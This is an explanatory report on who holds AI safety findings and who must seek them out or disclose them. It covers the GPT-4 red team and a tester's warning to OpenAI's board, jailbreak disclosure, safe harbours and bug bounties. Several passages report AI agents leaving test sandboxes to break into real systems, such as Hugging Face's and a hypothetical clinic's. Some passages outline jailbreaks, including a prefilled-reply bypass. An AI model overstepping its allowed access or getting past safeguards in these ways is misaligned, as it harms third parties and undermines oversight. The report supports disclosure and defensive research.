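# Safety findings held by outside evaluators and red-teamers: duties to ask for them and to disclose them

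## Who holds safety information, and what a duty to share it means

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities and unintended behaviour. Outside firms that they hire, government institutes, academics and occasionally competitors also test the models. Others find safety information by accident, for instance because a model has got into their computers. Any of them may hold a *finding*, meaning a result, transcript, flaw or incident that bears on how safe a model is.

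The person who holds a safety finding is often not the one who could act on it. A tester may know of a weakness that the company's directors don't know about, and a company may know of a break-in that the victim hasn't noticed. Who must ask for this information, and who must disclose it without being asked, depends on the country and the contract, and sometimes only on a statement in a press release.

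### What each party can see

The *developer* is the company that builds a model and decides on its release. It has the most information, including training data, versions of the model that never leave the company, logs of how its own staff use them, and records of past incidents. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that users, insurers, investors and policymakers can see little of how developers build, test and safeguard their systems. But people within a developer do not all know the same things. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that employees may tell a visiting reviewer about worries they have never raised with management.

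The *board* of directors oversees management and can overrule it, but relies on management for most of its information. Some developers have another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

An *outside evaluator*, whether or not under contract, tests a developer's models or reviews its safety claims without being on its staff. A *red-teamer* is an evaluator who attacks a model to find harmful behaviour or weak safeguards. Hired evaluators have mostly worked through an API, which lets one program send requests to another over the internet. They often get an unreleased version of the model, and they keep transcripts of what it did. They may also know their subject better than the developer does. For example, a biologist can judge whether a test measures the skills that a weapon-maker would lack or only textbook knowledge.

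When an evaluator tests a model through an API, the developer receives the test questions in plain text but almost never hands over the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). How much more an evaluator should see is disputed. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, recommends giving assessors only the minimum information that the task requires. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators who work inside a developer's offices to have the same access as a comparable employee, and to receive any further material they request unless the developer can give a specific reason to refuse.

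*Government institutes* also test models. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) examines chemical, biological and cyber misuse, effects on society, and models that carry out long sequences of actions on their own. An institute can draw on classified knowledge that a company lacks. Ten members, including the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, exchange methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) describes the network's work.

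Findings from publicly funded safety tests can go unpublished. In October 2024 about 40 researchers spent two days attacking several companies' AI systems, in an exercise that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran with an outside partner. They found 139 new ways to get past the systems' safeguards. The finished report was still unpublished the following August, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which relays claims by people close to the work that officials withheld it for political reasons. Company representatives had attended the exercise, so some developers may have learned things that the public did not.

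*Independent researchers* have no contract and usually no special access. They see what a determined user can get out of a product on sale. There are many of them, and together they cover more specialities than any company could hire for. Many work without a safe harbour, which is a developer's promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test in good faith and follow stated rules. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reports that companies often block such work through their terms of service or suspend researchers who report flaws.

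A *rival developer* has models of the same kind and the staff and tools to test them, which few other outsiders have. News Ghana's *AI Rivals' Safety Tests Expose Critical Flaws, Experts Warn* describes how OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the early summer of 2025, each giving the other access to models with some safeguards reduced. A rival also has a stake in any flaw it finds, because its own models may share it.

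An *incident reporter* is anyone who reports harm or unauthorised activity by a model, including the party that suffered it. Incident reporters see what happened where the harm occurred. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, the company recovered roughly 17,600 of the agents' actions, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. But the victim seldom knows at first which model was responsible, or why it acted.

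A *regulator* enforces rules and sees the information the law lets it demand, which can include confidential material from several competitors. The *public* sees the released product and whatever others choose or are required to publish. This is usually a *system card*, which a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. Brundage and colleagues warn that public information rarely includes the precise conditions of a test, and that readers cannot tell whether somebody softened or left out a bad result.

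### Asking, volunteering and where the duties come from

A *duty to ask* is an obligation to seek out findings that others hold. It falls most naturally on those who make decisions, such as a developer about to release a model or a board about to approve the release. A *duty to volunteer* is an obligation to pass on a finding without being asked. An evaluator may owe this duty to the developer, and the developer may owe it to a regulator or to a person in danger.

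A duty to ask for findings and a duty to disclose them cannot replace each other. People ask about what they already suspect, so a board that has never imagined a certain kind of accident will not ask about it. Disclosure depends on the holder understanding what a finding means, and a specialist firm may not know that an odd result contradicts something the developer has just told the public.

Either duty can come from a statute, a contract, a public commitment or ethics, and these differ a good deal in force.

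A *statute* binds companies whether or not they agree to it. California's SB 53 creates a duty to volunteer information. According to Charnock and colleagues, it requires developers of the most advanced models to send a state office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of those models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Illinois' SB 315 is closer to a duty to ask, because it requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the law.

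A *contract* binds only those who sign it, and it can either require or forbid disclosure. Nearly every hired evaluator signs a *confidentiality agreement*, also called a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which is a promise to keep certain information secret except from people whom the agreement names or the law protects. The contract may also give the developer a *redaction right*, the power to remove material from what the evaluator publishes. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a strict contract that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information in their reports without the developer's consent. Outsiders rarely read these contracts. Brundage and colleagues write that developers also have substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws on non-public information.

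A *public commitment* is a promise a company makes to the world at large. In September 2026 executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a White House document pledging, among other things, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The steps are voluntary, and the document did not explain how the reviews should work. Companies also make promises in their own safety policies. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Anthropic's policy at the time committed it to sharing test results with government bodies, its staff, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and summaries with the public. A company can revise such a policy on its own, and Anthropic rewrote this one in February 2026.

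*Ethics* covers duties that no law or contract imposes. A tester who learns that a model has damaged a stranger's computer may feel bound to warn the stranger. No court will enforce that duty, reasonable people disagree about how far it goes, and it may conflict with a confidentiality agreement that the tester signed in good faith. Charnock and colleagues therefore want assessment agreements to preserve whistleblowing rights, the legal protection for people who report serious danger or wrongdoing to the authorities. Such a clause would allow evaluators to speak up but would not require them to.

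Custom can make an ethical duty more definite. In software security, the custom of *coordinated disclosure* is that the finder of a flaw first tells those who can fix it, then tells the public after an agreed time. AI had no custom this settled when Nicholas Carlini, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, spoke at a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). He called his own practice ad hoc and said it was not clear whom the finder should tell about a flaw in a model that hundreds of other companies have built into their products.

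### One log, four failures

Suppose that a developer pays a testing firm to find out whether its newest model can break into computer networks. The firm builds a practice network that it believes is sealed off from the internet and lets the model attack it 5,000 times. But one setting is wrong, and in a single run the model reaches the internet, comes across a small clinic's server, guesses a password and copies a file of patient records.

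The firm's software writes every step to a log and automatically scores the run as a failure because the model never reached the practice target. The developer receives only a table of scores. Five months later, the log is still on the firm's disk and no one has opened it.

So far, nobody at the firm has read the logs that could show what happened, so the firm is not hiding anything. A duty to volunteer information achieves little unless the firm also has a duty to read its own logs. The law sometimes closes this gap with *constructive knowledge*, which means treating a party as knowing what reasonable care would have revealed.

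Now suppose an engineer at the firm opened the log in the second month while looking for another bug, saw what the model had done, and corrected the setting. Her managers kept quiet because they feared losing the contract. In this version **the holder did not tell**, so reading the logs more carefully would not have helped.

The developer may also have had a chance to learn of the problem. Suppose that in the third month it heard that another client of the same firm had run into trouble with a leaky test network. It could have requested the logs from its own runs or asked whether the bad setting had applied to them. It did neither, perhaps because the table of scores looked fine. In that case, the firm's silence only partly excuses the developer's failure to ask.

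Or let the firm behave well, and telephone the developer's security team on the day it reads the log. The team thanks the caller, tightens its procedures and closes the matter. The board does not hear of it, nor does any regulator, nor do the other developers who send their models to the same firm. The clinic still has no idea that a copy of its patients' records exists. **The developer did not pass it on.**

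These versions all look the same to the clinic, but they need different remedies. A law requiring developers to report the incidents they know about would, by itself, have helped the clinic only in the last version.

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three cases in which its models had reached real systems. Two of the organisations it managed to contact had noticed nothing beforehand. A commentary in SC Media raises a practical question for buyers of such tests: if an evaluator discovers three months later that it misconfigured a test, can it tell a client whether that client's runs were affected? According to the commentary, testing contracts cover the single engagement but not the infrastructure underneath it.

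### Why holders hesitate

The main reason to share a finding widely is that a flaw in one model is often present in others, as Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) points out. It adds that people who find flaws do not know what to report, when or to whom. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) likewise found a serious lack of channels for reporting a vulnerability to the many parties it affects. Developers cannot fix a flaw they never hear of, nor can customers protect themselves from it.

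Some findings are dangerous to publish, however, because a full account of how to bypass a model's safeguards can be used to do it. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department, suggests different levels of detail for different readers. Developers may need full details of the vulnerabilities, governments and other trusted bodies can receive sensitive material under controls, and the public should get enough to understand the result but not enough to repeat the attack. Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a test is of little use once its questions appear in a later model's training data.

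Trade secrets also complicate disclosure. A description of how a developer monitors its models may be both what a reader needs to judge the risk and what a competitor would most like to copy. A person with knowledge of past dealings between evaluators and AI companies told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

Finally, a court can order a company to produce a written finding. Charnock and colleagues note that a US federal court made Capital One produce a data breach report that a security consultant had written for the bank. They worry that this may discourage voluntary reviews of AI companies, because a developer that lets evaluators in takes on legal and reputational risks that a developer without evaluators avoids.

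## The GPT-4 red team and OpenAI's board, 2022–2023

In the autumn of 2022 Nathan Labenz, an unpaid red-teamer, told a member of OpenAI's board that he was worried about GPT-4, which the company released the following March. Labenz says that the director had never used the model, and that OpenAI dropped him as a tester soon after they spoke. Much of this account depends on his word, but other testers have described how the testing programme worked.

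### The testers and their terms

In August 2022, the month it finished training GPT-4, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in chemistry, nuclear risks, cybersecurity, law, education and many other fields. Murgia (2023), in *OpenAI's red team*, a Financial Times article, puts their number at 50. Each spent between 10 and 40 hours testing the model over several months, and most of those she interviewed earned about $100 an hour. Some found alarming capabilities. Andrew White, a chemical engineer, got the model to suggest a compound that could serve as a chemical weapon, and then to find a company that could make it.

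Labenz recalls little guidance from OpenAI beyond a request not to run benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) says that testers looking for new risks often get open-ended instructions, and that each must record what they typed, what the model answered and how serious the problem was. The developer can see from these records what its model did, but the tester doesn't learn what the developer will do about it.

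Secrecy was strict for at least some testers. In *All of Rachel Freedman's Comments + Replies*, Freedman recalls signing a non-disclosure agreement that covered even the programme's existence. OpenAI later released her from the agreement. She thought the programme had only 5 to 10 members, while Labenz counted about 30. Perhaps each saw only part of it. *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (Gaulkin, 2023) reports that a journalist approached several testers after the launch and none would describe specific tests. Later recruits faced similar terms. OpenAI (2023) offered to pay members of a standing red-team network under a non-disclosure agreement, and warned that some work might stay confidential indefinitely.

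### What Labenz found and whom he told

Labenz co-founded Waymark, a small company that makes video advertisements with AI. As an OpenAI customer, Waymark received an early preview of GPT-4 in late August 2022. Labenz was so struck by the model that he asked to join any safety review, and OpenAI let him into the red team's online channel. In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, he says he then tested the model for 80 hours a week for two months. He writes that only about half of the other participants were active, and that few of them knew how to get the best out of a language model.

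The first version Labenz tested would do anything a user asked. It explained how to kill the most people possible. When he posed as a radical who wanted to slow down AI, it proposed assassinating leading figures in the field and named some. OpenAI later published examples of harmful answers from this early version, so this finding does not depend on his account.

His more worrying finding concerned the safeguards. Late in the project, OpenAI supplied a "safety" version that it expected to refuse every category of unsafe request. Labenz said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that this version refused the question about mass killing when he asked it directly, but answered once he had written the opening words of a willing reply for it. OpenAI's staff asked whether he was really using the new version, then said they could not reproduce the problem, and he sent them screenshots.

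Labenz also asked what conditions the model had to meet before release, and how OpenAI would control its more powerful successors. The staff replied that the model was not the final version and that they had a plan but could not discuss it. Labenz thought GPT-4 was too weak to cause a catastrophe and told OpenAI that he supported the launch. But the models' abilities seemed to him to be growing faster than OpenAI's control over them, and he worried that the next model might be too dangerous to release.

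Labenz warned the team that he felt obliged to tell someone outside it, and says that they neither encouraged nor forbade this. He consulted a few friends in AI safety research, who had heard only rumours about the model. They advised him to stay within the chain of command and go to the board, because it included people who took the dangers of AI seriously. They also put him in touch with a director.

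The director, whom Labenz has not named, had seen a demonstration of the model and heard that it was good. The director had not tried it but was confident of getting access if they asked. Labenz, a customer, had by then used it for two months. He urged the director to try the model and to look into the gap between its abilities and OpenAI's controls. The director thanked him and agreed to look into it.

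Soon afterwards the staff who ran the red team, having heard that he was talking to people outside OpenAI, called him to an online meeting and ended his participation. He says another red-teamer had alerted them, apparently out of fear that news of such a powerful model would speed up the race between developers. The director then wrote to him that the team had said he was guilty of "indiscretions", and that the director would pursue the matter internally.

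If this is accurate, the director did ask, but asked the people whose work Labenz was criticising. They answered with claims about his conduct, which, even if true, did not show whether the safeguards worked. The director could have checked that in an afternoon by using the model or calling another red-teamer, and may have done so later. Labenz had no way of knowing, since the correspondence ended there.

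OpenAI had a reasonable complaint. If Labenz worked under terms like Freedman's, he probably broke them when he described the model to his friends. Telling a director is different, because directors are part of the company and must keep its secrets, and a tester who knew how to reach the board would not have needed to talk to friends.

### OpenAI's side, and Labenz's second thoughts

Labenz is the only source for the conversation with the director, the removal and the note about indiscretions. He made them public in November 2023, a year after the events and days after the board had dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. In an earlier episode of The Cognitive Revolution, *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg*, from two weeks after GPT-4's release, he mentioned reports to OpenAI's "broader leadership" and said that the programme had wound down. He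 later said he had kept the rest back partly to protect his company's relationship with OpenAI. He therefore had something to lose by speaking, which makes it less likely that he invented the account. But he concedes that his memory of the conversation may have shifted with retelling.

He is also the main source for OpenAI's reasons. Its staff told him that he had seen a brief, early stage of the work, and there is support for this. Ahmad and colleagues point out that versions with few safeguards do not show how safe the product will be for users. Lauren Kahn, who tested GPT-4 for military and security risks, told Gaulkin that she "didn't think it was that scary", and she and other security testers told Murgia that its answers grew much safer over the period. Many red-teamers called OpenAI's assessment rigorous, but Aviv Ovadya, another member of the red team, disagreed in Marketplace's *GPT-4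 needs more robust testing, “red team” member says* (2023).

Labenz came to think better of OpenAI. ChatGPT, launched in November 2022, used a weaker model than the one he had tested and had far stronger safeguards, though users soon found ways round them. He wrote to tell the team so. By late 2023 he judged that OpenAI's safety effort had certainly not been negligent, partly because of its support for outside audits and its promise of a fifth of its computing power for research on controlling future systems. (OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for that research in May 2024.) He had also warned the company that showing testers frightening behaviour while telling them nothing could radicalise some of them, and he says it agreed to do some things differently.

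He still had one complaint. During the project he had submitted, in the format OpenAI requested, a prompt that made the model act as a fraudster who tricks people into revealing personal details. He says it worked on every version of GPT-4 until November 2023, and he reported it again after each update. OpenAI thanked him each time, but an outside red-teamer cannot tell whether the company had weighed the risk and decided that a fix could wait, or whether nobody had dealt with the report.

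### Did the board have a duty to ask?

In 2022, OpenAI's highest authority was the board of a Delaware nonprofit that controlled the for-profit company. Delaware law imposes a *duty of oversight* on directors, usually called the Caremark duty after a 1996 case about a health-care company whose employees had paid doctors for referring patients. The court wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for reporting important information to them.

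The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the rule in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors are liable if they utterly fail to set up any reporting system, or if they have one and consciously ignore the information it produces. In both cases the claimant must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty, so carelessness is not enough. This makes the test much harder for claimants to meet than a constructive knowledge test would be.

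Such claims nearly always fail, but in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) the court allowed a shareholders' suit to go ahead. Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received positive tests for the bacterium, but the board had no food safety committee and no regular time to discuss the subject, and its minutes did not mention the results. The court reasoned that food safety was central to a company that made only ice cream. Managers had their own safety procedures, but these did not defeat the claim because nothing required managers to report to the board.

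OpenAI's situation resembles the one in *Marchand*. Its stated mission is to make powerful AI safe and beneficial, so it can hardly treat the safety of its best model as a side issue. If the directors had no regular way of hearing what outside testers found, the case suggests that they should have created one.

A court probably wouldn't have gone so far, though, and OpenAI's nonprofit status is the smaller obstacle. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court applied ordinary corporate duties to the directors of a charitable foundation and added a special duty to advance its charitable purpose. This arguably gave OpenAI's directors more reason to ask about safety than the directors of a normal company would have. But a charity has no shareholders to sue on its behalf, so enforcement falls mainly to the state's attorney general, who has many other responsibilities.

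The larger obstacle is that GPT-4 was unreleased and almost unregulated. Successful oversight claims have usually involved a breach of law, or at least a field with detailed safety rules, such as food or aviation. Delaware judges have been reluctant to hold directors liable for misjudging a business risk, and no American statute in 2022 set a safety standard for language models. GPT-4 also had not yet harmed anyone, so there was little to sue over. Directors may also rely in good faith on what a company's officers tell them. A director who received a warning, raised it with the responsible staff and accepted their answer is probably not liable, even if the answer was poor.

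The law probably did not require any director to try GPT-4 or interview a red-teamer. It did require the board to try in good faith to set up a reporting system, which plausibly should have covered serious safety findings. The case for asking more of directors rests on their role, which was to judge whether management was developing AI safely. They could not do this well if management chose everything they saw.

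### What directors heard, then and now

Former directors have since said that the board often learned things late. They gave evidence in a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a competitor, accused the company of betraying its charitable purpose. Helen Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Tasha McCauley described growing doubts about whether the board was exercising meaningful oversight of the for-profit arm, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports.

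Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal panel that reviews models before release (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). A board that relied on that panel would also have been misled.

*There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that when Altman was asked in court about the directors' accusations of dishonesty, he mostly said that he was unaware of them or wanted to see the specific testimony. The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said that he would appeal (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026). The suit was about OpenAI's charitable purpose, so the verdict doesn't settle what the board should have heard about safety. The testimony makes Labenz's account of an uninformed director more believable, but it doesn't confirm his conversation.

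OpenAI has since given safety oversight to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a release. In September 2024, the company said its leadership would brief the committee on safety evaluations. These briefings can include an outside tester's results, but only after management has received and summarised them. OpenAI has not announced a way for testers to report to the committee directly.

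Employees who work with outside evaluators could pass findings upwards, but that route also looks uncertain. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the committee. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they argue that their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns and to work openly with outside experts. One of the three had been the technical contact for METR, an outside evaluator, during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI defends the dismissals and alleges a "breach of trust" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives have asked Altman to protect whistleblowers (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

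In 2022, Labenz and the red-team staff held the findings, and one director heard of them after about two months. In March 2023 the public learned how the early model had behaved, and that November it learned that Labenz had approached the board. No statute obliged Labenz to tell the director or OpenAI to tell its board, and the testers' confidentiality terms discouraged disclosure. The directors had only their general duty of oversight, which almost certainly did not oblige them to seek out a red-teamer.

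## Flaws found by independent researchers

Labenz could reach the staff who ran OpenAI's red team because the company had let him into their online channel. An independent researcher who finds a flaw in a product on sale has no such contact and, unlike a contracted tester, no client to notify. The flaw is often a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak depends on the details of one question, while a *universal jailbreak* works for a wide range of harmful requests.

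### Where a finder can go

A researcher who finds an ordinary security flaw in an AI company's software usually knows where to report it. Researchers at Hacktron AI, a cybersecurity start-up, used Anthropic's Claude to get into an OpenAI employee's ChatGPT account and OpenAI's private code repository. They were taking part in OpenAI's *bug bounty*, a programme that pays outsiders who report flaws. They reported what they had done, and OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities, according to Rai in *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems*.

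Flaws in a model's behaviour are harder to report. The fullest recent account is by Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers before release. They write that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from whatever disclosure programmes they have.

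Researchers who look for jailbreaks usually break the developer's rules. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, explain that a developer's usage policy lists forbidden uses, and its terms of service let it close the account of anyone who breaks the policy, or sue them. A researcher who wants to know whether a model will explain how to build a weapon has to ask it, and the policy forbids asking. Stanford CRFM adds that bans on "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection can also deter research if they are read broadly.

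In the talk *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, on a paper of the same name, Longpre says that people who find a flaw tend to keep quiet, email one company, or post it on social media. Those who keep quiet may not know whom to tell, or may fear losing an account they need for other work. Emailing one company is quick, but it doesn't alert other developers whose models share the flaw. Those who post want to publish before someone else does, but attackers can read the post before anyone has fixed the flaw.

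The fear of suspension also affects what people study. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who choose milder subjects, such as text instead of provocative images, and who share sensitive results only with close contacts. This evidence comes from informal conversations among themselves and their colleagues. They note that it excludes anyone who decided against safety research altogether, so it may understate the problem.

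### The safe harbour proposal of 2024

Longpre and colleagues reviewed the policies of seven developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Inflection, Cohere and the image-generator company Midjourney. They knew of public-interest researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, with Midjourney suspending the most. They withheld most details to protect the people involved and describe only one case, in which an artist reported that Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem". The company repeatedly suspended the artist without warning or explanation. Lost fees in such cases soon add up to hundreds of dollars.

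The review found signs of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Several of the companies promised not to sue people who found security flaws, such as a way into another user's account, but the promises mostly left out jailbreaks and harmful content. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith and was therefore protected, so researchers can't rely much on those two companies' promises.

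Longpre and colleagues asked developers for a legal safe harbour to protect researchers from lawsuits and a technical one to protect them from account suspension. The American statutes that matter most for the legal safe harbour are the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which lets a company sue over unauthorised access to a computer, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which lets it sue people who get round technical locks on copyrighted works. Under the legal safe harbour, the company would treat the research as authorised, waive any terms of service that forbid it, and make the researcher's good faith known if someone else sued. The company could not protect anyone from prosecution. In some places it is a crime to generate certain images for any purpose, and only a government can make an exception.

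Without the technical safe harbour, a company could keep its promise not to sue and still end the research by cutting off access. Longpre and colleagues want companies to make reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith researchers, to hear appeals openly and to reinstate people they have wrongly suspended. Companies could also let universities or non-profits approve researchers in advance. The approving body would be responsible for any misuse of the access it granted.

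One objection is that criminals could call themselves researchers. The proposed protection from lawsuits handles this well because it depends on what a person did. Researchers must test only the permitted systems, leave other people's data alone, report promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. A court can check all this afterwards, and someone who had sold a jailbreak would not qualify. Protecting accounts is harder, because a developer that notices a user extracting instructions for a weapon has to decide at once whether to cut the user off, and can't wait for a court. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that telling researchers from attackers is the main difficulty. Advance approval would help, though it would bring back some of the gatekeeping they object to.

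Stanford HAI reports that more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting a safe harbour in March 2024. Many AI companies had already pledged at the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. OpenAI acted first, extending its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal. By July 2024 it promised to protect research into model issues generally, but it directed reports of these issues to a separate form and normally paid nothing for them.

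In January 2026, HackerOne, whose platform many companies use to run their bounties, was offering a standard text for any company to adopt. Those that do agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action and grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The text protects research only on systems that the adopting company owns or controls. It is unclear how many leading developers have adopted it. Anthropic had closed one of its disclosure programmes by May 2026, when HackerOne's entry for it listed the older safe harbour for security research. The field for AI research was blank, but it may simply never have been filled in. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also asks its signatories to protect some outside researchers.

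### Flaw reports and a coordination centre

A safe harbour makes it less risky to look for flaws, but the report still has to reach people who can act on it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre, Klyman and 32 others, proposes borrowing three practices from software security: standard reports, disclosure programmes run by developers, and safe harbours. Staff of Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face helped write it.

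As Stanford CRFM summarises the proposal, a *flaw report* records which system has the flaw, when the finder saw it, what it is, how to reproduce it and which of the developer's policies it violates. Tags help the recipient decide what is urgent. If the flaw is a harmful output, the report should also state how often the model produces it in response to relevant prompts. A model may answer the same question differently each time, so a single screenshot shows only that the model produced the output once. The finder may have to give more information if the flaw has already harmed someone or if an attacker is using it.

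Each developer would run its own disclosure programme, with a page where people can report flaws anonymously and stay in contact while staff reproduce and fix them. The developer would publish its testing rules, accept reports of a broad range of flaws, and exempt anyone who follows the rules from liability. Many companies offer only an email address, which provides few of these features. The paper also designs bounties for safety flaws, since most existing bounties pay only for security flaws.

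The paper proposes a Disclosure Coordination Center for *transferable* flaws, meaning those that similar systems share. It would pass each report to everyone who can help, including other developers, suppliers of training data, sites that host models, companies that build products on them and government agencies. The public would hear after a delay that the centre sets.

Suppose a researcher finds a universal jailbreak in one company's chatbot. She tries it on two rival chatbots and on an *open-weight* model, one whose weights anyone can download, and it works on all of them. She files a single report listing the prompts, dates, model versions and success rates. Staff at the centre repeat her tests and ask a biologist whether the answers are dangerous. Then they send the report to all four developers on the same day and ask her to publish nothing for 90 days.

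Two developers update their filters within a week. Another finds that its fix also blocks ordinary questions from biology students, and asks for an extra month. If the centre agrees, businesses with products built on that model will stay exposed, and won't know it unless the centre warns them privately. If the centre refuses, the researcher may publish while the jailbreak still works. The open-weight developer can repair its next version but can't recall the copies already downloaded. The researcher should therefore probably never publish the prompts. She can still report that the jailbreak existed, which models it affected and how long each developer took to respond.

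A centre like this would hold working jailbreaks that attackers would want to steal, and every extra recipient could leak them. Software security has faced the same risk for decades. Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center, part of the Software Engineering Institute, has taken in vulnerability reports, arranged repairs among the companies affected and published advisories afterwards. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that feeds AI flaw reports into the CERT process. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call it early-stage and note that it depends on developers choosing to take part. They add that members of the Frontier Model Forum, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have an information-sharing agreement, and they want the members to publish how much they use it.

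### What the bounties cover

OpenAI's first bounty, opened in 2023, excluded safety problems in models because they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to the terms quoted by TechTarget. Google still takes this position. SecurityWeek reports that Google left jailbreaks out of its bounty for AI products at launch, arguing that a reward programme was the wrong format for problems with content. Google asks researchers to report these problems using the buttons in its products instead, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute the reasoning, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

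OpenAI now pays for some jailbreaks, but only in private programmes. The public Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched in March excludes jailbreaks but covers, for example, hidden text that hijacks a user's AI agent at least half the time. In July OpenAI (2026) made its separate biology bounty permanent and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a similar finding. For comparison, OpenAI's security bounty pays up to $172,000, including bonuses, for an exceptional flaw, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026).

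| Programme | Open to | Jailbreaks accepted | Top reward for a jailbreak | May the finder publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology | Accepted applicants | Universal, biological | $50,000 | No, under an NDA |
| OpenAI, public safety bounty | Anyone | None | None | Not applicable |
| Anthropic, model safety | Accepted applicants | Universal, biological | $35,000 | Only with Anthropic's consent |
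| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 cyber programme, as described by Barton-Cooper and Gleave | Anyone | Cyber | None | Yes, once the parties agree on timing |
| Google, AI products, as described by Infosecurity Magazine | Outside researchers | None | None | Not applicable |

The paid programmes impose strict secrecy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) put all prompts, answers, findings and communications under an NDA. Participants in Anthropic's programme may say that they took part, but need the company's express consent to disclose any jailbreak, "even resolved ones". Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign such an agreement just to tell a company about its flaws.

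These terms cause the most trouble when a jailbreak works on more than one developer's model. A researcher who reports a jailbreak to Anthropic and then finds that it also works on a rival's model seems to need Anthropic's permission to warn the rival. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call this situation legally ambiguous. Anthropic is more open about other kinds of flaw. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), which covers security flaws, encourages researchers to work with other AI organisations, and its programme for cyber jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5 explicitly allows finders to tell other developers.

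Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute that openness to pressure from the US government, which had suspended access to Fable 5 days after its launch. But Anthropic may also have had a safety reason to be stricter about biology, where a published jailbreak could help someone make a weapon. A jailbreak that one company has repaired may still work on another company's model, which is an equally good reason to keep the prompts from the public and to let the finder tell the other company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose terms along these lines. Agreements should keep prompts and harmful answers confidential, let researchers describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed period, and make exceptions for governments and other affected developers.

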